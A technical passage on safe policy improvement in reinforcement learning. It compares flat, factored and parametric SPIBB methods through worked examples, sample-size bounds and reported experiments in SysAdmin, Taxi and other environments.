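A small example shows that this can make the guarantee fail, even if the structure is correct and all known pairs are estimated perfectly.

Suppose a plant has two pumps and a fuse. Each running pump earns 1 per step. If both pumps run at once, the fuse blows, which ends all earnings for good. Episodes start with both pumps off. The baseline policy starts one of them at random and then waits, so the log never contains a state with both pumps running.

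Suppose pump A is running. Could the algorithm start pump B? It needs three components, and the log has plenty of samples for each:

- Pump B comes on when started, as the first steps of many episodes show.
- Pump A keeps running when left alone.
- The fuse holds while only pump A is running.

The dependency function records the action only for the pump that the action starts, so these samples count even though the baseline never started B while A was running. That state-action pair and the baseline's own action, waiting, are both known, so the algorithm may switch from waiting to starting B.

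The next state has both pumps running. The log has no sample of what happens to the fuse in this state, so every state-action pair here is in the bootstrapped set. The new policy copies the baseline and waits, but the fuse blows anyway.

The estimated model's prediction here depends on an arbitrary choice, because the estimate for an unseen component is 0/0. Suppose the software assumes that an unseen variable does not change. With γ = 0.95 and returns counted from the moment pump A is running, starting pump B has an estimated return of 39, compared with 20 for the baseline. The new policy's true return is 1 + 0.95 · 2 = 2.9. The theorem would guarantee a gain of nearly 19 over the baseline, but the new policy's return is actually 17.1 lower.

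A flat method cannot have this problem, because it only takes actions that the baseline often took in the same state, so the log also records what tends to follow them. The factored method loses this protection when it pools samples. This matters most for deterministic baselines, where the method can help most. The danger is probably smaller in SysAdmin, because random failures keep producing new combinations of working and broken machines.

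Other ways of handling missing data also have problems. Engelen and colleagues describe a convention that disables an action without data in the estimated model, but in the pump example this would leave no action available once both pumps run. A variant of the algorithm in Simão's thesis gives bootstrapped pairs no successor, so their estimated future reward is zero. This is cautious if all rewards are positive. However, if we subtract 2 from every reward in the pump example, the rewards become costs and zero is the best possible future reward. Starting the second pump then has an estimated return of −1, compared with −20 for the baseline, although its true return is −37.1.

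There is a way to check a computed policy for this problem. Let w be the share of discounted time that the policy spends in bootstrapped pairs when it runs in the estimated model. If the rewards are known, a standard argument bounds the error in the policy's estimated value by

γVmax · (ε + 2w)/(1 − γ)

The 2 is the largest possible L1 error, and no smaller error can be assumed for a bootstrapped pair. If w is close to zero, the single-step bounds are enough and the semi-MDP argument isn't needed. In the pump example w is 0.95, so the single-step bounds can't be relied on. The baseline may also visit bootstrapped pairs often, but its value can be estimated directly from the returns in the log.

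### Eight machines in a ring

How many samples does the theorem ask for when its conditions do hold? Take the SysAdmin ring of eight machines again, with its 256 joint states, nine actions and 2,304 state-action pairs, and let δ be 0.05. The flat threshold is

m = (2/ε²) · [log(2,304/0.05) + 256 · log 2] ≈ 376/ε²

samples per pair. Nearly all of this comes from the term 256 · log 2.

In the factored version, each machine has eight parent settings. With separate components for each action, including for a machine being restarted, there are 8 × 9 × 8 = 576 components. The threshold is

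mᵢ = (2 · 8²/ε²) · log(576 · 4/0.05) ≈ 1,374/ε²

samples per component, more than three and a half times the flat threshold. The logarithm has shrunk from about 188 to 10.7, but the factor |X|² = 64 more than cancels this.

The factored method still needs fewer transitions because each one adds a sample to eight components at once. If the log covers all states and actions evenly, a component receives one sample every 72 transitions on average, and a state-action pair receives one every 2,304. Reaching the threshold everywhere then takes about 99,000/ε² transitions with the factored method and 867,000/ε² without it, almost nine times as many.

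Merging components would help mainly by speeding up this accumulation. If the machines are identical and restarts always work the same way, the whole network needs only nine components, but this lowers the threshold only from 1,374/ε² to 842/ε² because |Q| is inside the logarithm.

With 20 machines and 21 actions, the flat threshold rises to about 1.45 million/ε² samples for each of 22 million state-action pairs. The factored threshold is about 10,000/ε² samples for each of 3,360 components. If the logged data were spread evenly, the factored method would need about 19 million times fewer transitions.

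### A tighter bound for flat methods

These comparisons overstate the factored method's advantage, because the original flat threshold is unnecessarily high. Wienhöft and colleagues replaced its 2^|S| term with a polynomial one, without changing the algorithm or requiring knowledge of the structure.

They split each transition into a series of yes-or-no draws. Suppose an action can lead to states s₁, s₂, s₃ or s₄. The transformed environment first draws whether the next state is s₁. If not, it moves to an auxiliary state and draws whether the next state is s₂, and so on. Only the ordinary states count as time steps for discounting, so every policy keeps its value. Each distribution now has two outcomes, which replaces 2^|S| with 2² = 4. The transformed environment has more states, at most |S|²|A|, but this number is inside the logarithm.

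The transformation is needed only for the proof. Auxiliary states late in the series have fewer samples than the original pair, but they have only one action, so the policy has no choice to change there. The proof therefore also seems to need the semi-MDP argument to cover these poorly sampled states.

The resulting threshold is

N = 32Vmax²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(8|S|²|A|²/δ)

Engelen and colleagues later restated this bound with ζ in place of ζ². That must be a slip, because the original has the square in both the theorem and the overview table, and without it the result would depend on the units of reward. For a tolerated loss of 0.1, omitting the square makes the sample count ten times too small.

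To compare this with the other thresholds, ignore the predicted improvement and set ζ = 4εVmax/(1 − γ). The factor in front of the logarithm then becomes 2/ε², as in the original flat threshold. For eight machines this gives about 41/ε² samples per pair instead of 376/ε². The table lists the three methods for three sizes of network, with all sample numbers in units of 1/ε² and the log again spread evenly:

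| Machines | Method | Distributions | Samples for each | Transitions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Flat, original | 2,304 | 376 | 867,000 |
| 8 | Flat, two-successor | 2,304 | 41 | 95,000 |
| 8 | Factored | 576 | 1,374 | 99,000 |
| 12 | Flat, original | 53,248 | 5,706 | 304 million |
| 12 | Flat, two-successor | 53,248 | 54 | 2.9 million |
| 12 | Factored | 1,248 | 3,315 | 345,000 |
| 20 | Flat, original | 22 million | 1.45 million | 32 trillion |
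| 20 | Flat, two-successor | 22 million | 78 | 1.7 billion |
| 20 | Factored | 3,360 | 10,001 | 1.7 million |

At eight machines, factoring no longer has a proved advantage. The tighter flat bound requires slightly fewer transitions than the factored bound, though the difference is smaller than the slack in either formula. At 12 machines the factored method needs about an eighth as much data as the flat one, and at 20 about a thousandth. The flat total grows with the number of joint states, which doubles with every added machine. The factored total grows roughly with the cube of the number of machines, since |X|² contributes two powers and the number of actions contributes one.

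Assuming even coverage favours the factored method. A well-run network spends most of its time with nearly all machines working, so in a real log a few joint states appear very often and most appear rarely. In the common states, pooling adds few samples to those the flat method already has, while the factored threshold for eight machines is 33 times the tighter flat one. A flat method could therefore certify those states sooner, and the factored method's advantage is in the rarer states.

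The same trick would not lower the factored threshold for on-off variables, because each component already has only two outcomes. For a variable with ten values, it could remove part of the term 2¹⁰, but the factor |X|² would remain. Sharper concentration inequalities have much the same limits. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) improve on a classical bound for the L1 error of estimated distributions in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*. Their improvement is larger when there are many possible outcomes, as in the flat method.

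All of these thresholds are still enormous. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerated loss of 10 percent of Vmax, ε has to be 0.00125, so 1/ε² is 640,000. The factored method then needs about 880 million samples per component in the eight-machine network, or 63 billion transitions if they are evenly spread. Wienhöft and colleagues also describe their own requirement, more than 10 million samples per state-action pair for an MDP of 100 states, as infeasible in practice. Simão and Spaan used a threshold of 10 in their SysAdmin experiments, which is far too low for the theorem to give a meaningful guarantee.

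### Combining the uncertainty without adding it up

The factor |X|² comes from summarizing each component's uncertainty as a single L1 error and then adding these errors. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid this in their work on robust factored MDPs. They keep a separate set of plausible distributions for each component and look for the policy with the best worst-case value over all combinations.

Each set is built from confidence intervals. For example, if a machine failed in 3 of 40 recorded cases, an exact binomial calculation gives a range for its true failure probability. These ranges are narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1, which the L1 inequality does not account for. A component with no data gets the set of all possible distributions.

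Planning is the difficult part because the products of plausible distributions generally form a non-convex set, which makes the worst case hard to find. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case lies at a combination of corner points of the component sets, but the number of corner points can grow exponentially. So they also consider two approximations, both of which include all of these products and some distributions that cannot be formed this way.

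Interval arithmetic, the simpler approximation, multiplies the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together. Suppose machine 1 works with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and machine 2 works with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. Then the probability that both work is between 0.02 and 0.18, and the probability that only machine 1 works is between 0.14 and 0.54. Treated separately, these ranges allow the first probability to be 0.18 while the second is 0.14. That combination is impossible, because the first is 0.18 only when p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, which makes the second 0.42. Planning against such impossible cases makes the policy too cautious.

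McCormick relaxation, a technique from global optimization, excludes many of these cases. It keeps p and q as variables and constrains their product with four linear inequalities. For example, (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) cannot be negative, so pq ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02. Solving a linear program then gives the worst case. On all seven test problems and at every uncertainty level tested, this value matched the exact method's to the reported precision. Interval arithmetic was off by 8 to 36 percent when each probability was uncertain by 0.025.

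The approach also saves data. Schnitzer and colleagues ran a flat robust method on a million trajectories and measured how many each factored method needed to guarantee the same performance with 99.99 percent confidence:

| Problem | Adding L1 errors | Interval arithmetic | McCormick relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysAdmin | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Stock trading | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
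| Aircraft avoidance | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen lake, two agents | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
| Two delivery drones | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

In SysAdmin, adding L1 errors, the method behind the SPIBB threshold, reduced the data needed by only a quarter, while McCormick relaxation reduced it by a factor of about 77. This fits the calculation above, in which summing errors requires more data as the number of variables grows. In the drone problem, which has only two factors, adding L1 errors did better than interval arithmetic. McCormick relaxation is limited by computation, because its linear program grows with the number of joint next states and thus exponentially with the number of factors.

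These results don't transfer directly to safe policy improvement. The data came from a learner that kept exploring and updating its policy, not from a fixed baseline. The guarantee also differs, because it gives a lower bound on the new policy's value without comparing it to a baseline. To use it for safe policy improvement, one would have to compare that bound with the baseline's value, estimated from the log. If the bound is cautious, this comparison can reject a policy that is better than the baseline.

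But the guarantee holds regardless of how the data were collected, and it needs no argument about options. In the pump example, the fuse's behaviour with both pumps running would be completely unknown. The worst case is that it blows, so the planner would leave the second pump off.

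## How much data does a known structure save in experiments?

Simão and Spaan compared their factored algorithms with the flat ones in three simulated experiments, using thresholds far below those their theorem requires. In one problem, Factored Πb-SPIBB needed less than half as much data as the flat version to start improving on the baseline. In a later experiment, Simão found a much larger saving in a problem with more variables. With a moderate amount of data, however, a factored learner with no safety constraint did better on average than every safe method.

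### The experiments

Two of the experiments use the SysAdmin ring of eight machines. The other uses Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and drops them off at another. The state has four variables: the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location (one of the four places or inside the taxi) and the destination, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 joint states.

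| Experiment | Joint states | Actions | Steps per trajectory | Baseline | Flat threshold | Factored threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 500 | 6 | up to 200 | softmax | 10 | 20 |
| SysAdmin | 256 | 9 | 40 | softmax | 50 | 10 |
| SysAdmin | 256 | 9 | 40 | always the second-best action | 50 | 10 |

A softmax baseline gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. Simão and Spaan built theirs from the optimal action values, which they could compute because they had the true model.

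For each log size, they generated a log with the baseline, ran every algorithm on it and estimated the return of each new policy from 1,000 simulated runs. They report averages over 1,000 repetitions. Simão adds in his thesis that they generated the logs of different sizes independently instead of extending the smaller ones.

Simão and Spaan measured safety by the 1 percent quantile, the return that 99 percent of the repetitions exceed. This is a milder test than the one Laroche and colleagues used, the average over the worst 1 percent of runs, because the quantile does not depend on how bad the ten worst of 1,000 results are. Simão and Spaan also recorded the number of bootstrapped pairs and the average L1 error of the estimated transition model.

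The experiments compare flat and factored versions of Πb-SPIBB, Π≤b-SPIBB, and an unconstrained learner that adopts the optimal policy of its estimated model. All six algorithms are given the reward function and plan with γ = 0.99, and the factored ones are also given the correct structure.

### Savings in Taxi

Factored Πb-SPIBB found policies better than the baseline from logs of 20 trajectories, while flat Πb-SPIBB needed 50. The relaxed factored version, Factored Π≤b-SPIBB, improved on the baseline with only 5. The ratio of 50 to 20 is a rough estimate because Simão and Spaan tested only certain log sizes. If they tried 10, 20 and 50, for example, the true ratio could be from just over 1 to 5.

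At 50 trajectories, the methods differ widely in how much they improve:

| Method | Mean return | 1% quantile | Gain in mean over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.91 | −27.09 | – |
| Unconstrained flat learner | −16.43 | −27.24 | 9.48 |
| Unconstrained factored learner | 5.56 | −4.71 | 31.47 |
| Πb-SPIBB | −24.36 | −26.54 | 1.55 |
| Factored Πb-SPIBB | −5.94 | −9.72 | 19.97 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | −16.60 | −19.70 | 9.31 |
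| Factored Π≤b-SPIBB | −1.08 | −4.32 | 24.83 |

With the same amount of data, factoring raised the gain of Πb-SPIBB from 1.55 to almost 20. The flat version gained little because fifty trajectories contain at most 10,000 transitions, or about three per state-action pair, which is below its threshold of 10. Most pairs therefore stay in the bootstrapped set, and the new policy is almost the same as the baseline.

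The quantiles are not precise to the two decimals reported. The baseline policy is the same in every repetition, yet its 1 percent quantile is 1.18 below its mean, presumably because returns are estimated from a finite number of simulations. A difference of a few tenths between two quantiles therefore means little, and the unconstrained flat learner's −27.24 is not clearly worse than the baseline.

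Taxi is not an especially good problem for factoring. When the taxi moves, its next position depends only on its current one, so one estimate can pool samples from all 20 combinations of passenger location and destination. But the effect of a drop-off can depend on all four variables, and then no samples can be pooled. Simão notes, citing earlier work by Strehl and colleagues, that a DBN is not the ideal way to represent this problem.

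This may also explain part of the gap between the two factored SPIBB methods. If drop-off samples do not pool across states, Factored Πb-SPIBB needs 20 samples of a drop-off in a given state, twice as many as the flat method. Until it has them, it must keep dropping the passenger off in the wrong places as often as the baseline does. The relaxed version can stop doing so, and because it is given the reward function, it needs no samples to determine the penalty for a mistaken drop-off.

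### Larger savings with more variables

In SysAdmin with the softmax baseline, the number of bootstrapped pairs under the factored methods fell quickly between 20 and 200 trajectories. At 200, these methods had stopped bootstrapping and performed as well as the unconstrained factored learner.

A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If the log covers all states and actions evenly, each component receives one sample every 72 transitions, as in the sample-size calculation for the theorem. An average of 10 samples per component then takes 720 transitions, or 18 trajectories. Reaching the flat threshold of 50 for all 2,304 pairs would take 115,200 transitions, or 2,880 trajectories. A softmax baseline is unlikely to cover states and actions evenly, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the difference.

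Simão's thesis reports the largest saving, in a simulated stock market with three sectors and two stocks per sector. Factored Πb-SPIBB with the correct structure needed around 50 trajectories to find the optimal policy, while the flat version needed 10,000. Simão describes the relative performance in a SysAdmin ring of nine machines as similar. Both experiments also tested algorithms that learn the structure from the log. Each experiment had only 50 repetitions, so its estimate of the worst 1 percent rests on essentially one run, though this matters less when the difference is as large as 200-fold.

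The Taxi and stock market results measure different things. In Taxi, the methods started to improve at 20 and 50 logged trajectories, whereas in the stock market they reached the optimum at 50 and 10,000. Still, one would expect a larger saving in the stock market, since its model has more variables and each depends on only a few others.

### A baseline that never varies its action

Only the factored algorithms improved on the deterministic SysAdmin baseline; even the unconstrained flat learner failed to. More data barely reduced the flat model's error, while the factored model's average error fell to 0.5, low enough for some state-action pairs to leave the bootstrapped set.

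This is the clearest advantage of factoring in the three experiments, because a flat method could not match the factored one with any amount of data from this baseline. But the result covers only one baseline in one environment, and both favour factoring. The second-best action changes with the condition of the network, and random failures keep changing that condition.

### When the unconstrained learner does better

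In Taxi with 50 trajectories, the unconstrained factored learner had the highest mean, 5.56, compared with −1.08 for the best safe method. Its 1 percent quantile, −4.71, was within the evaluation noise of the best, −4.32. Factored Πb-SPIBB, the only factored method for which Simão and Spaan state a safety theorem, did clearly worse on both measures.

The safety constraint helped when logs were small. Simão and Spaan report that with only a few trajectories, both unconstrained learners produced policies worse than the baseline, while the SPIBB methods stayed safe. Somewhere between a few trajectories and 50, the factored model became accurate enough that the constraint mainly stopped the algorithm from making good changes. Experimenters can easily see where this happens because they have the true environment, but someone with a single log and no simulator cannot tell whether 50 trajectories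 are already enough.

The quality of the baseline matters too. The Taxi baseline's return is more than 31 points below the unconstrained factored learner's, so a new policy had a lot of room to improve on the baseline and relatively little room to do worse. Laroche and colleagues saw the same pattern in randomly generated flat MDPs. When the baseline was poor and highly random, the unconstrained learner was among the best methods in both average performance and safety, and SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. When the baseline was near-optimal, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe.

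A controller that engineers have tuned for years is probably more like the second case, so the Taxi result is weak evidence against using a safety constraint with such a controller. The result does suggest that structure contributed more than the constraint did once there was a moderate amount of data. Factoring alone raised the unconstrained learner's 1 percent quantile from −27.24 to −4.71.

### Tuned thresholds and proved thresholds

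Simão and Spaan chose their thresholds by searching for the smallest values that kept each algorithm safe in each environment. We can see how far these values are from the theory by fixing a threshold and δ and computing the possible loss from them, as Engelen and colleagues describe.

The table uses δ = 0.05 and the threshold formulas from the original flat and factored theorems. The last column gives the number of samples needed for an L1 error ε of 0.005. With γ = 0.99, the error term in the guaranteed loss is 400εVmax, and no policy can lose more than 2Vmax. If we ignore the predicted improvement, the theorem therefore gives a nontrivial bound only when ε is below 0.005.

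| Environment | Method | Threshold used | Implied L1 error | Samples needed for an error of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Flat | 10 | 8.5 | 29 million |
| Taxi | Factored | 20 | 3.2 to 5.0 | 8 to 20 million |
| SysAdmin | Flat | 50 | 2.7 | 15 million |
| SysAdmin | Factored | 10 | 11.7 | 55 million |

The ranges for Taxi cover every possible number of transition components, from 1 to 12,000. All four implied errors are above the maximum of 2, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in any of these experiments. The tighter bound by Wienhöft and colleagues lowers the implied SysAdmin error for the flat method to about 0.9, which is below the maximum, but the guarantee would still allow a loss of more than 360Vmax.

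The safety in these experiments is therefore an empirical finding, and it partly reflects the search for thresholds, which would have excluded any that produced unsafe policies. The experiments show that small safe thresholds exist in these environments, but not that a threshold of 10 or 20 would be safe in a new one. A practitioner can't repeat the search, because it requires evaluating many policies in the true environment, which safe policy improvement is meant to avoid.

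Low thresholds can also be unsafe. Laroche and colleagues found that flat Πb-SPIBB was slightly unsafe in their 25-cell grid with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories. With data from a random policy, both SPIBB versions were not completely safe at thresholds up to 10 with datasets of up to 20 trajectories.

Tuning also affects the size of the measured saving. In SysAdmin, a component pools 32 joint states, so with even coverage it collects samples 32 times as fast as a state-action pair. The tuned factored threshold is one-fifth of the flat one. Together these give the 160-fold difference between 18 and 2,880 trajectories. But according to the original theorems, the factored threshold should be about 3.7 times higher than the flat one for the same error.

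Wienhöft and colleagues avoided this problem in their flat experiments by choosing a threshold for standard SPIBB, calculating its guaranteed loss and giving their new methods the thresholds that carry the same loss. The best of these methods began to improve on the baseline in the grid with datasets about half as large. In SysAdmin, the same rule would match a flat threshold of 50 with a factored threshold of about 183, which takes roughly 330 evenly spread trajectories to reach. The factored method would then need about a ninth of the flat method's data. In Taxi, the rule would allow a factored threshold of 3 to 7, lower than the 20 found necessary in the search. Relative to the flat threshold, the factored threshold derived from the theorems would therefore be too high in SysAdmin and too low in Taxi.

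An example shows why so few samples per component can be enough in SysAdmin. Suppose each of the eight machines has an even chance of running at the next step. With 10 samples per component, the factored estimate of the joint distribution has an average L1 error of about 0.7. With 50 samples of the joint next state, the flat estimate has an error of about 1.6, because at least 206 of the 256 possible next states never appear in the sample. A well-run network is more predictable, which helps the flat method, but the lower factored threshold still need not be an artefact of the search.

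### A simulated steel plant

All of these environments are small, and their baselines come from the optimal solution. *Safe Optimization of Steel Manufacturing with Reinforcement Learning* (Kosiorek, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft, provides a more realistic test. It uses a steel plant simulator with hand-written scheduling rules and models the simulator as an MDP.

The plant described in Simão's thesis melts scrap metal in batches, and each batch travels in a ladle through stations for melting, decarburization, refining and casting. Similar batches must be cast together in sequence, but the time each step takes is random. The policy decides when to launch the next ladle. Launching too early leaves ladles waiting, while machines sit idle if the launch is too late. The simulator's built-in rule uses the time since the last launch, and the new policy could also use the positions of all the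 ladles.

According to Simão, both the flat and the factored SPIBB algorithms steadily improved on the built-in rule, with a better production yield and less idle time. He gives no figures for the improvement or the amount of data. Kosiorek reports in the abstract that safe policy improvement needed fewer samples than methods that explore, with especially promising results when the baseline was highly random, but that the factored algorithms required too much computation in this setting. Both accounts could be correct if the factored algorithms only ran on smaller versions of the problem, though neither author confirms this. Either way, this case does not show how much data factoring saves.

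The computational problem is expected, because Factored Πb-SPIBB still goes through every joint state when it plans. The built-in rule probably made this worse. SPIBB has to look up the baseline's action probabilities in each state, so the state must include everything the baseline uses, even if the new policy doesn't need it. Here that means the time since the last launch. If the simulator recorded this time in 60 steps, the number of joint states could grow 60-fold.

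For a flat method, such a variable also spreads the samples over up to 60 times as many states. A factored method can avoid this. The time since the last launch presumably does not affect how the ladles move once their positions and the current action are known, so it would not be a parent of the ladle variables. The ladle components would need no additional data, but the planner would still have to list all the extra states.

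The case also showed that a hand-written baseline may not be defined in every state, a problem the theory leaves out. Its designers only had to specify actions for states that the plant reaches under their rule. Simão warns that even a small deviation can lead to a state the rule does not cover. SPIBB would normally copy the baseline in such a state, but the baseline has no action there to copy.

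As in the pump example, a flat SPIBB method avoids this problem if the baseline produced the log. The problem can occur if someone added random actions to the rule to collect more varied data, or if a factored method chooses an action that the baseline never took in that state. A real operating rule for the two pumps might well not cover the state with both running, since that state never occurs under the rule.

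Simão recommends modelling the problem as an MDP as early as possible, so that practitioners can define the operating rule on the same states the learning algorithm uses later. He also advises collecting data with policies that try a wider range of actions. Both steps have to come before the log exists, and the second means running a more varied policy in the real plant.

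## What other known structure can be used to share samples?

Factoring does little for the 25-cell grid that Laroche and colleagues used. The next cell depends on the current cell, so each combination of cell and action has its own distribution, and samples can't be pooled across them. Splitting the position into a row and a column doesn't help, because a step changes one of them but never both, which violates the independence assumption. But if the floor is equally slippery everywhere, all of these distributions depend on a single unknown number, so they can share samples.

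Engelen and colleagues use knowledge of which probabilities are equal, rather than which variables are independent. Their parametric SPIBB pools samples from state-action pairs that follow the same formulas. They also propose two ways to delete actions that cannot be optimal, whatever the unknown parameters are.

### One slip probability for a whole grid

A parametric MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are formulas over unknown parameters. Engelen and colleagues allow the formulas to be any polynomials with rational coefficients. In their version of the grid, a move goes in the intended direction with probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. The same p applies to every cell and action. Setting p to a value such as 0.75 gives an ordinary MDP.

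The user supplies the states, actions, rewards and formulas, and so also a complete list of which states can follow which. Every listed transition must have a probability above zero. Only the parameter values are unknown, and parametric SPIBB never solves for them. It treats the formulas as labels and checks which are equal, a technique known as parameter tying.

Two state-action pairs belong to the same class if their outgoing transitions carry the same set of formulas. Parametric SPIBB then changes the flat algorithm in two places:

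- To estimate P(s′ | s, a), it counts all transitions in the class that carry the same formula as this one, and divides by the number of times the log contains any pair in the class.
- A pair is a known pair if the total count of its class reaches the count threshold.

Two outcomes of the same state-action pair cannot have the same formula, but the three slips in the grid do. Adding an intermediate state solves this. The agent slips into that state with probability 1 − p, then moves to each of the three other cells with probability one third.

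Suppose the grid has no inner walls, and an agent that walks into the outer wall stays where it is. Its 100 state-action pairs then form three classes. The last column shows how many evenly spread transitions each class needs to reach a threshold of 200:

| Move | Pairs | Formulas | Transitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cell outside the corners | 84 | p, 1 − p | 238 |
| From a corner, away from the wall | 8 | p, 2(1 − p)/3, (1 − p)/3 | 2,500 |
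| From a corner, into the wall | 8 | (1 + 2p)/3, 2(1 − p)/3 | 2,500 |

A flat method would need 20,000 transitions. The classes also don't depend on which action the agent took, so a log of only rightward moves would be enough to estimate what happens when the agent moves up.

### Why partly shared formulas don't pool

The corner moves also involve p, but their samples don't count towards the large class. Engelen and colleagues show why with an example of three actions. Suppose action a succeeds with probability x, action c with probability y, and action b has three outcomes with probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y. If the log contains a few samples of a and c, all successes, the estimates of x and y are both 1. The estimated probabilities of b's first two outcomes would then add up to 2. Pooling only pairs with identical sets of formulas avoids this, because all the estimates in a class come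 from the same samples and always add up to 1.

This wastes information, and Engelen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate ignores some of the constraints implied by shared parameters. One could fit x and y to all the data jointly, but the safety proof relies on counting samples of whole distributions, so a joint fit would need a new error bound.

A modeller can sometimes recover the lost samples. When the agent moves away from a corner, the log shows whether it slipped, so adding an intermediate slip state would give these state-action pairs the formulas p and 1 − p and move them into the large class. This doesn't work when the agent moves into a wall from the corner, because the log doesn't show whether it stayed there by hitting that wall as intended or by slipping against the other one.

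*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) pools samples more finely. It combines the counts for each individual formula wherever that formula occurs and learns an interval for its probability instead of a point estimate. The intervals don't have to add up to 1, since a planner can consider only the distributions that fit inside them. But parameter tying still requires the formulas to be identical. Two outcomes with probabilities p and 2p would share no samples, although either probability determines the other.

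### How this differs from pooling by parents

Simão and Spaan's factored method shares samples between cases with the same distribution over the next values of one variable. Moving right from cell 7 leads to cell 8, and from cell 12 to cell 13, so these distributions cover different values even though the probabilities match. Parametric SPIBB can pool them because it compares the formulas for the probabilities, not the destinations. However, it requires the user to know where every transition leads, whereas the factored method requires only the parents of each variable.

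In the SysAdmin ring of eight machines, the factored method has the advantage because it pools 32 joint states per component without assuming that any machines are alike. The probability of a joint next state is a product of eight machine probabilities. If every machine has its own parameter for each parent setting and action, no two joint states have the same set of formulas under the same action, so parametric SPIBB pools nothing. Even if all machines were identical, it would pool little more than states that are rotations or mirror images of one another.

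The two methods also accumulate errors differently. Parametric SPIBB estimates each next-state distribution as a whole, so it doesn't sum errors across variables and its threshold has no |X|² factor. It can use the flat thresholds unchanged, including the tighter two-successor bound.

Engelen and colleagues argue that the flat safety proof still applies because pooling only merges identical experiments. This is true of single steps, but the gap in the factored proof reappears. Suppose each pump in the earlier plant starts with the same unknown probability q, regardless of what else is running. Starting pump B while pump A runs then belongs to the same class as starting either pump from rest, so it counts as a known pair even though the baseline never tried it. The log still has no data on what happens to the fuse when both pumps run. In their experiments, every baseline gives every action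 some probability, so this gap could matter only while the log is small.

### Deleting actions without any data

Some actions are poor choices whatever the unknown probabilities are. Game-based pruning finds them by replacing chance with a player who picks the next state. A hostile player gives each state a worst-case value W(s), and a helpful player gives it a best-case value B(s):

W(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ · min W(s′)]

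B(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ · max B(s′)]

The inner minimum and maximum run over the states that can follow s under action a. W(s) and B(s) depend only on the rewards, the discount factor and the graph of possible transitions, and the true optimal value of s always lies between them. If an action's best case, R(s, a) + γ · max B(s′), is below W(s), no optimal policy takes that action, so the algorithm deletes it.

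For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step as long as the operator leaves it alone. An overhaul earns nothing during its own step and leaves the machine either improved, earning 2 per step forever, or broken, earning nothing. A patch also earns nothing during its own step and leaves the machine either slow, earning 0.5 per step forever, or broken. With γ = 0.9, a reward of r per step forever is worth 10r. Leaving the machine alone guarantees 10, so W is 10. The best case is 0.9 · 20 = 18 for the overhaul and 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 for the patch. The algorithm deletes the patch without any samples because even its best case is below 10, and keeps the overhaul because it might be worth more than 10.

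When an action's best case exactly equals W(s), the algorithm may delete it only if some policy with the best possible worst case is certain to eventually get a better outcome than the worst case. The true value of the state is then strictly above W(s).

SPIBB benefits from deleting an action because it no longer has to copy the baseline's probability for that action. But the theorem only shows that an optimal policy avoids the action, and a SPIBB policy is usually not optimal. Suppose the baseline leaves the machine alone 50 percent of the time, overhauls it 30 percent and patches it 20 percent, and that overhauls almost always break the machine while patches almost always leave it slow. The baseline's return is then about 2.55.

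If only leaving the machine alone has enough samples, SPIBB must keep overhauling 30 percent of the time. When the 20 percent probability of the deleted patch action goes to leaving the machine alone, the return falls to about 1.89, because waiting now mostly postpones a disastrous overhaul. Giving some of that probability to the overhaul would lower the return further. The value of 10 requires leaving the machine alone forever, which SPIBB doesn't allow here.

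The flat safety proof requires the baseline to be one of the permitted policies. If the baseline ever takes an action that pruning deletes, it is no longer permitted, so pruning can break the guarantee relative to the baseline even though it preserves the optimal policy.

### Asking a solver

Game-based pruning ignores the formulas, so it can keep choices that are never optimal. Suppose one route to a prize requires a single jump that succeeds with probability p, another requires two such jumps in a row, and any failed jump ends the attempt. Both routes can succeed or fail, so their best and worst cases are the same and the pruning keeps both. But p² is smaller than p for every p between 0 and 1, so the two-jump route is never optimal.

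Engelen and colleagues propose finding such actions with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. They write the equations for the values of all states as constraints, with the parameters as unknowns. The solver searches for parameter values at which the action would be worth taking. If there are none, the action can be removed. One version compares the action's value with the worst-case value W(s). A sharper version, which the jumping example requires, compares it with the state's actual optimal value.

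This turned out to be far too slow. Engelen and colleagues tested a single state-action pair in the 25-cell grid, which has only one parameter. The solver Z3 took six hours to establish that the pair could not be deleted, and another solver, cvc5, had not finished at the 12-hour time limit. At six hours per pair, checking all 100 pairs would take 25 days. They used default settings and a simple encoding whose size grows quadratically with the model, so it may be possible to speed up the method, but they left it out of their other experiments.

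### Five environments

They compared the remaining methods with standard SPIBB on logs of increasing size, and repeated each experiment with 1,024 random seeds. They report the mean return over all seeds, over the worst 10 percent, and over the worst 1 percent. They used a threshold of 200 throughout, and also ran Rock-Paper-Scissors with a threshold of 1,000.

| Environment | States | Actions | Parameters | Share of non-optimal actions in baseline | Pooling | Game-based pruning |
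|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | helped | no effect |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 | helped | no effect |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | 1/20 | no effect | helped |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | 1/20 | helped | no effect |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | 1/20 | helped | helped |

Pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude in Gridworld and Rock-Paper-Scissors. Pruning reduced it by up to two orders of magnitude in the environments where it helped, and combining the two methods worked best in Taxi. The flat and pooled methods used the same threshold, so these savings don't depend on tuning, unlike those Simão and Spaan measured.

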